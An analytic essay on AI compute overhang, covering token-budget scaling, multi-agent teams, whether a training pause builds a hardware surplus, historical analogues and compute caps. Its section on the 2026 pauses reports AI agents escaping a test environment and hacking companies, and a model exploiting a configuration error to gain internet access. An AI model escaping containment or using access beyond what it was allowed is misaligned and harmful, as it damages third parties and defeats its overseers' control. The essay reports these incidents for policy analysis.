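The model's competition mathematics score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so returns look steeply diminishing when counted per token. It gained 4.8 percentage points per doubling between 500 and 2,000 tokens, 8.7 between 2,000 and 4,000, and 6.3 between 4,000 and 6,000. AISI reports the same logarithmic pattern in its cyber tests, where each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. With this pattern, even a modest improvement on a hard task can require a budget many times larger.

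How far extra compute keeps helping depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that results kept improving well past the usual compute budget on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands into a computer). According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or comes late. Extra compute would therefore hardly help an AI whose experiments take weeks.

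These results probably overstate the gain in some tasks, because a model that is told whether each answer is right can keep guessing, and few real jobs provide that feedback. The test also included only 12 FrontierMath problems. On the other hand, the methods were deliberately simple, and newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones. AISI expects performance on the simulated network to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

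In the network test, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. New models thus improved the result almost sixfold in eighteen months, while ten times the tokens improved it at most 1.6-fold. If each further tenfold increase added the same number of steps, a thousand times the tokens would improve the result at most 2.8-fold. The newer model also used more training compute, so its advantage doesn't come from software alone. But hardware owners who could only let an existing model think longer would have gained much less than those who could train a new one.

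### Many agents on one task

Splitting a task among several agents is the quickest way to apply a large hardware surplus to it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving both the same total compute. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

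Teams lose to single agents because each member has only part of the information and must pass it on in messages, which use up tokens and leave things out. Agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their results, multiplied errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a central coordinator. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead was just as large. The 45% threshold is only a tendency, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in performance.

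Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among agents, so their results show the drawbacks of splitting work but not the full benefit of surplus hardware. With a thousand times the hardware, each agent could have the whole budget that the single agent had. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on tests where a model simply answers a question, and least on tasks where it must repeatedly change files or settings on a computer and build on its earlier changes.

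Even independent attempts need someone to judge them. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, combined three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus and by majority vote. Consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points and majority vote raised it by 0.5, while using three times as many tokens. Choosing the best of the three runs using the answer key would have added 4.5 points, but an AI working on an unsolved problem has no answer key.

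## Whether pausing AI development builds up an overhang

A hardware surplus can also build up because people decide to stop training larger models. If governments ban large training runs for a few years while chips keep improving, AI ability may jump when the ban ends. People who make this argument conclude that steady progress is safer than a pause.

The best-known version comes from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written in 2023 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman preferred a gradual transition to AGI because it gives people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. They expected an earlier AGI to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". But he also thought the leading developers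 might at some point have to agree to slow the growth of the compute they use for new models.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the same case and adds that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases the overhang. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, worried about a ban that stopped large training runs but let developers keep improving algorithms and buying hardware. He thought that after such a ban, progress might be much faster and the international race more intense than if nobody had paused.

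A related argument is about how many groups could build a powerful AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that at first only a few rich companies or countries will be able to afford the hardware for a superhuman AI. As hardware gets cheaper, more groups will be able to afford it, including some that are too small to pay for a safety team or to attract inspectors' attention. He therefore suggests that large, well-funded developers should stay at the frontier of hardware, so that one of them builds a superhuman AI first. He admits that this might speed up AI and leave less time for safety research, so the overall effect "could easily be negative".

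### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose the computing power of the largest clusters grows 2.5-fold a year. After a two-year pause, developers have

2.5² = 6.25

times the hardware they had at the start. Without the pause, they would have had 2.5 times as much after one year and the same 6.25 times after two. The pause adds no hardware. It removes the models that developers would have trained in between, and with them the chance to study those models and get used to them.

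A 6.25-fold increase is not enormous. The training compute of leading language models has recently grown fivefold a year, which amounts to the same increase in 14 months.

Better software can add to the jump. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, developers catch up with where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped and remain behind by the length of the pause. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, depending on what continues during the pause.

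Take the 2.5-fold growth in hardware and assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then normally grows 7.5-fold a year. If it is *J* times as large at the end of a pause of *T* years as at the start, then

jump in years of normal progress = log *J* / log 7.5,

lasting delay = *T* − jump.

The table applies this to a two-year pause. The rows with slower hardware growth use 1.5-fold a year, roughly the yearly increase in how much hardware a fixed budget can buy as chip prices fall.

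| During the pause | Hardware | Software | Effective compute (*J*) | Jump (years) | Lasting delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software both continue | 6.25 | 9 | 56 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hardware slows, software continues | 2.25 | 9 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Hardware stops, software continues | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Hardware continues, software stops | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Hardware slows, software stops | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
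| Both stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

The jump and the delay always add up to two years, so the larger the overhang a pause leaves, the shorter the lasting delay. Karnofsky's partial ban, shown in the first row, postpones only what would have happened during the pause. An AI that would have arrived six months into the pause arrives about eighteen months late, while one due just after the pause isn't delayed at all.

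The first row is also the least realistic. Developers find some software improvements only by training large models, so software would probably progress less than threefold a year if they couldn't train them. A new training run also takes months. But the table assumes that developers return to their old rate of growth, and a race after the pause could make them spend faster than before.

### Chips and software while developers wait

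*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post drafted in 2023, distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less useful than it seems. Its main objection to the stronger claim is that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI progress needs. Companies would invest less in chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so using up the overhang after a pause might take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without the pause.

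One reader replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. The reader assumed that a new generation of gaming chips would come out every year, each four times as fast as the last, making hardware 64 times as fast (4³) after three years. Algorithms would improve at least as much, for a combined gain of 4,096 times (64²). If developers were also willing to double their spending every year, they could do a training run with about 32,000 times the effective compute.

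The hardware figure is much too high. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 49% a year, a dollar buys only 3.3 times as much computation after three years. With software improving threefold a year and the reader's growth in spending, the total is

3.3 × 27 × 8 ≈ 700.

If software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the total is about 26,000, close to the reader's. Either way, most of the increase would also have happened without a pause, in smaller steps.

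The same reader and others doubted that a pause would reduce demand for chips much. Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and people would still want to use existing models. Another reader estimated that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if a pause stopped only the largest training runs, and thought no broader pause was politically possible.

Games matter much less to the chip market now than in 2023, but the use of existing models matters more. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a September 2026 analysis by the investment firm Invesco, attributes growing demand for computing mainly to better models and wider adoption. Invesco thought a slowdown would threaten the demand from better models, but that cheaper versions of existing models would keep adoption growing. This supports the rows of the table in which hardware slows but doesn't stop.

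Hardware growth can also slow without a pause. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports a stock market crash in November that wiped out about $3 trillion. It attributes the fall in AI shares mainly to doubts about revenue, and cites a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If investors react this strongly to doubts about revenue, they would probably not fund 2.5-fold growth through a long ban on better models.

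AI Impacts adds that AI progress contributes to further progress, because current models help researchers work, earn money for the next models, attract staff and produce useful data. A developer that stops training loses some of these benefits, which makes it less likely to catch up fully.

The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts points out that a hardware surplus does no harm while a stable limit keeps anyone from using it. The danger is that a government lets the limit expire, a court strikes it down, or a rival country's progress causes panic and a sudden repeal.

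### Racing to avoid an overhang

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the argument that if the smartest AIs always need much of the world's hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast ones.

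They think such an AI might be clever enough to design much better algorithms and chips, after which the same hardware could run a thousand better AIs. As evidence that AI can become far more efficient, they note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb. They add that the hardware used to train an AI may be enough to run many copies of it.

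This second point is strong, because current methods already have this effect. Racing therefore doesn't prevent a surplus of hardware. But a pause could still be harmful, since developers who train the same AI on a larger cluster afterward can run even more copies of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and they don't believe that building more capable AIs as early as possible will solve this. Soares has argued that the problem needs serial effort, meaning work in which each step builds on the last. A pause would give researchers more years for this work, even if they had no better models to study.

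OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that remains true, researchers may learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous AI than from a month with today's models. AI Impacts also thinks time is more useful shortly before powerful AI arrives, when people can see better what such systems look like.

The table's growth rates give an idea of how much of this time a pause could remove. Suppose the most useful models for safety research are those with at least a tenth of dangerous AI's effective compute. With effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, developers normally take about 14 months to cross that range. After a pause with full catch-up, they could cross it in one training run of three or four months.

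*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that researchers lose time only if developers use up the surplus faster than they would have passed through the same capability levels without a pause. It suggests that even an unpaused takeoff might last only a couple of years, so the loss would be large only if developers used up the surplus within months, or a year at most. A pause also gives researchers more time directly if AI would otherwise have become dangerous during it.

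McAleese guessed that a superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That yearly reduction is about 300 times the risk he thinks asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add in a year. However, he thinks the risks from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, might be about as large as the risk from AI this century, and a safe AI might help reduce them. His guesses about safety research assume that every year of it is equally valuable, which people who worry about overhang deny.

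Critics also accuse Altman of not believing his own argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say he used overhang as an excuse to rush ahead and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. A reader of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* asked why somebody worried about an overhang would raise money for AI chip manufacturing. If extra factories raised annual growth in hardware from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold, the surplus after two years would be 12.25-fold instead of 6.25-fold. Altman wanted AGI early so that it would arrive while there was less hardware, and the extra factories would remove that advantage.

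This is a good reason to doubt that overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. McAleese's version gives a rich developer a reason to buy more chips, but no reason to increase the world's supply, which would make hardware cheaper for small groups too.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses cause jumps in progress, the history of other technologies should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs, from the organization's earlier investigation of sudden technological progress and from a database with 135 entries. The researcher looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

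The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept improving engines during and after the war, and developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach its old trend before progress paused again.

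Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but their pause came from the technology itself. Most generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, whenever physicists replaced a design that had reached its limits. These cases resemble the late breakthrough that Shulman and Sandberg describe more than a pause imposed by a government.

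Bans provided no clear example either. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept producing it. The researcher found no reliable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that the price fell suddenly. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

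It is unusual to expect a technology to catch up with its old trend after a delay, as nuclear power shows. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules made them much more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. Nobody claims that costs would fall a millionfold, which is what catching up with the old trend would require.

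AI Impacts concludes that there are no good examples of a pause building up an overhang, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. It suggests that governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules, that investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and that demand for the field's main input falls.

A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on computing, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. The land speed record supports this objection. Its main input, the engine, kept improving for other reasons, and it is the only case in the search where growth sped up after a pause with an outside cause. But racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI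 developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips.

Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested another case, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the great powers' fleets until 1936 while aircraft kept improving. By one reader's count, which treats an escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the US Navy went from 7.3 aircraft carriers at the start of World War II to 61.2 in 1945, an eightfold increase. The AI Impacts researcher found that the available tonnage figures were not accurate to within a factor of two. Another participant pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan, and would have done so even without the treaty.

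Jumps after pauses were rare in the search, but so were long pauses that ended completely. Because the several hundred graphs include so few real tests, the rarity of jumps is weak evidence about what would happen if governments banned large training runs and later lifted the ban completely.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training several times in 2026. In July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for the new abilities.

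In August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of them on 1 October. Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

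These pauses were too short to build up much surplus hardware. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by less than 4% in two weeks and about 8% in a month. If software also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow by 18% in a month. Gains of that size would not be noticeable among the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

The pauses covered training, evaluation and internal use, which need not affect how many chips a company orders. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, wrote in September that AI companies still had to secure infrastructure for rapidly growing demand. The halt to internal use may also have slowed software research, since OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on AI coding systems. OpenAI resumed under stricter conditions, with no internet access during training of its most advanced models.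 None of this shows what would happen after every developer had paused for several years.

Most of the year's appeals did not ask for such a pause. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

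In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Altman backed him. Invesco doubted that the companies were serious. Hsiao pointed out that a coordinated slowdown would also ease the companies' finances, but that no public evidence shows this was the motive. Altman's use of the overhang argument raised a similar suspicion, since a company can profit from arguing for speed or for delay.

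### Limiting hardware as well

If the danger comes from hardware that piles up during a pause, governments could limit the hardware too. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's Law as a possible protection against a late breakthrough, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

McAleese also thought slower hardware progress might be better than a race to the frontier, because it would keep the number of possible builders small without taking time away from safety research. But chip makers have strong reasons to resist, and he considered it more practical to restrict large amounts of computing power to trustworthy organisations. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* preferred delaying chip factories, because the owners of a large factory that opens five years late can't make up the lost time as easily as programmers can.

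A limit on new hardware leaves two problems. In the table, effective compute still grows ninefold in two years if hardware stops growing but software research continues. The existing stock of chips might also already be far larger than a new design needs. The same reader therefore wanted much lower compute limits, perhaps a hundredth as high, for systems that work very differently from current language models. A regulator would have to set such a limit without knowing how much hardware the new design needs.

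In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that companies use less of their computing power to make AI more capable. The rest would go to customers, safety research and similar work. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on research that makes AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

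The cap would create an overhang that developers could use very quickly if the cap were lifted. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially devotes 64% of its computing power to such research. If a government suddenly lifted a 15% cap, the company could increase this research more than fourfold by reassigning chips it already runs.

Competition with China could make a limit in one country hard to keep. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by restricting compute, but probably not all of it. One reason is that returns to compute diminish, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less ability.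 If ChinaTalk is right, an American limit is less likely to end in a panic. Diminishing returns would also make the jump in ability after a pause smaller than the increase in hardware suggests.

AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for what will follow a limit on training compute, such as safety audits of each large training run or a ceiling that rises gradually. When the two-year pause in the example ends, a government could raise the ceiling 2.5-fold, then another 2.5-fold a year later. Developers would then have to train one of the intermediate models that the pause had skipped, and researchers would have a year to study it before the next increase.
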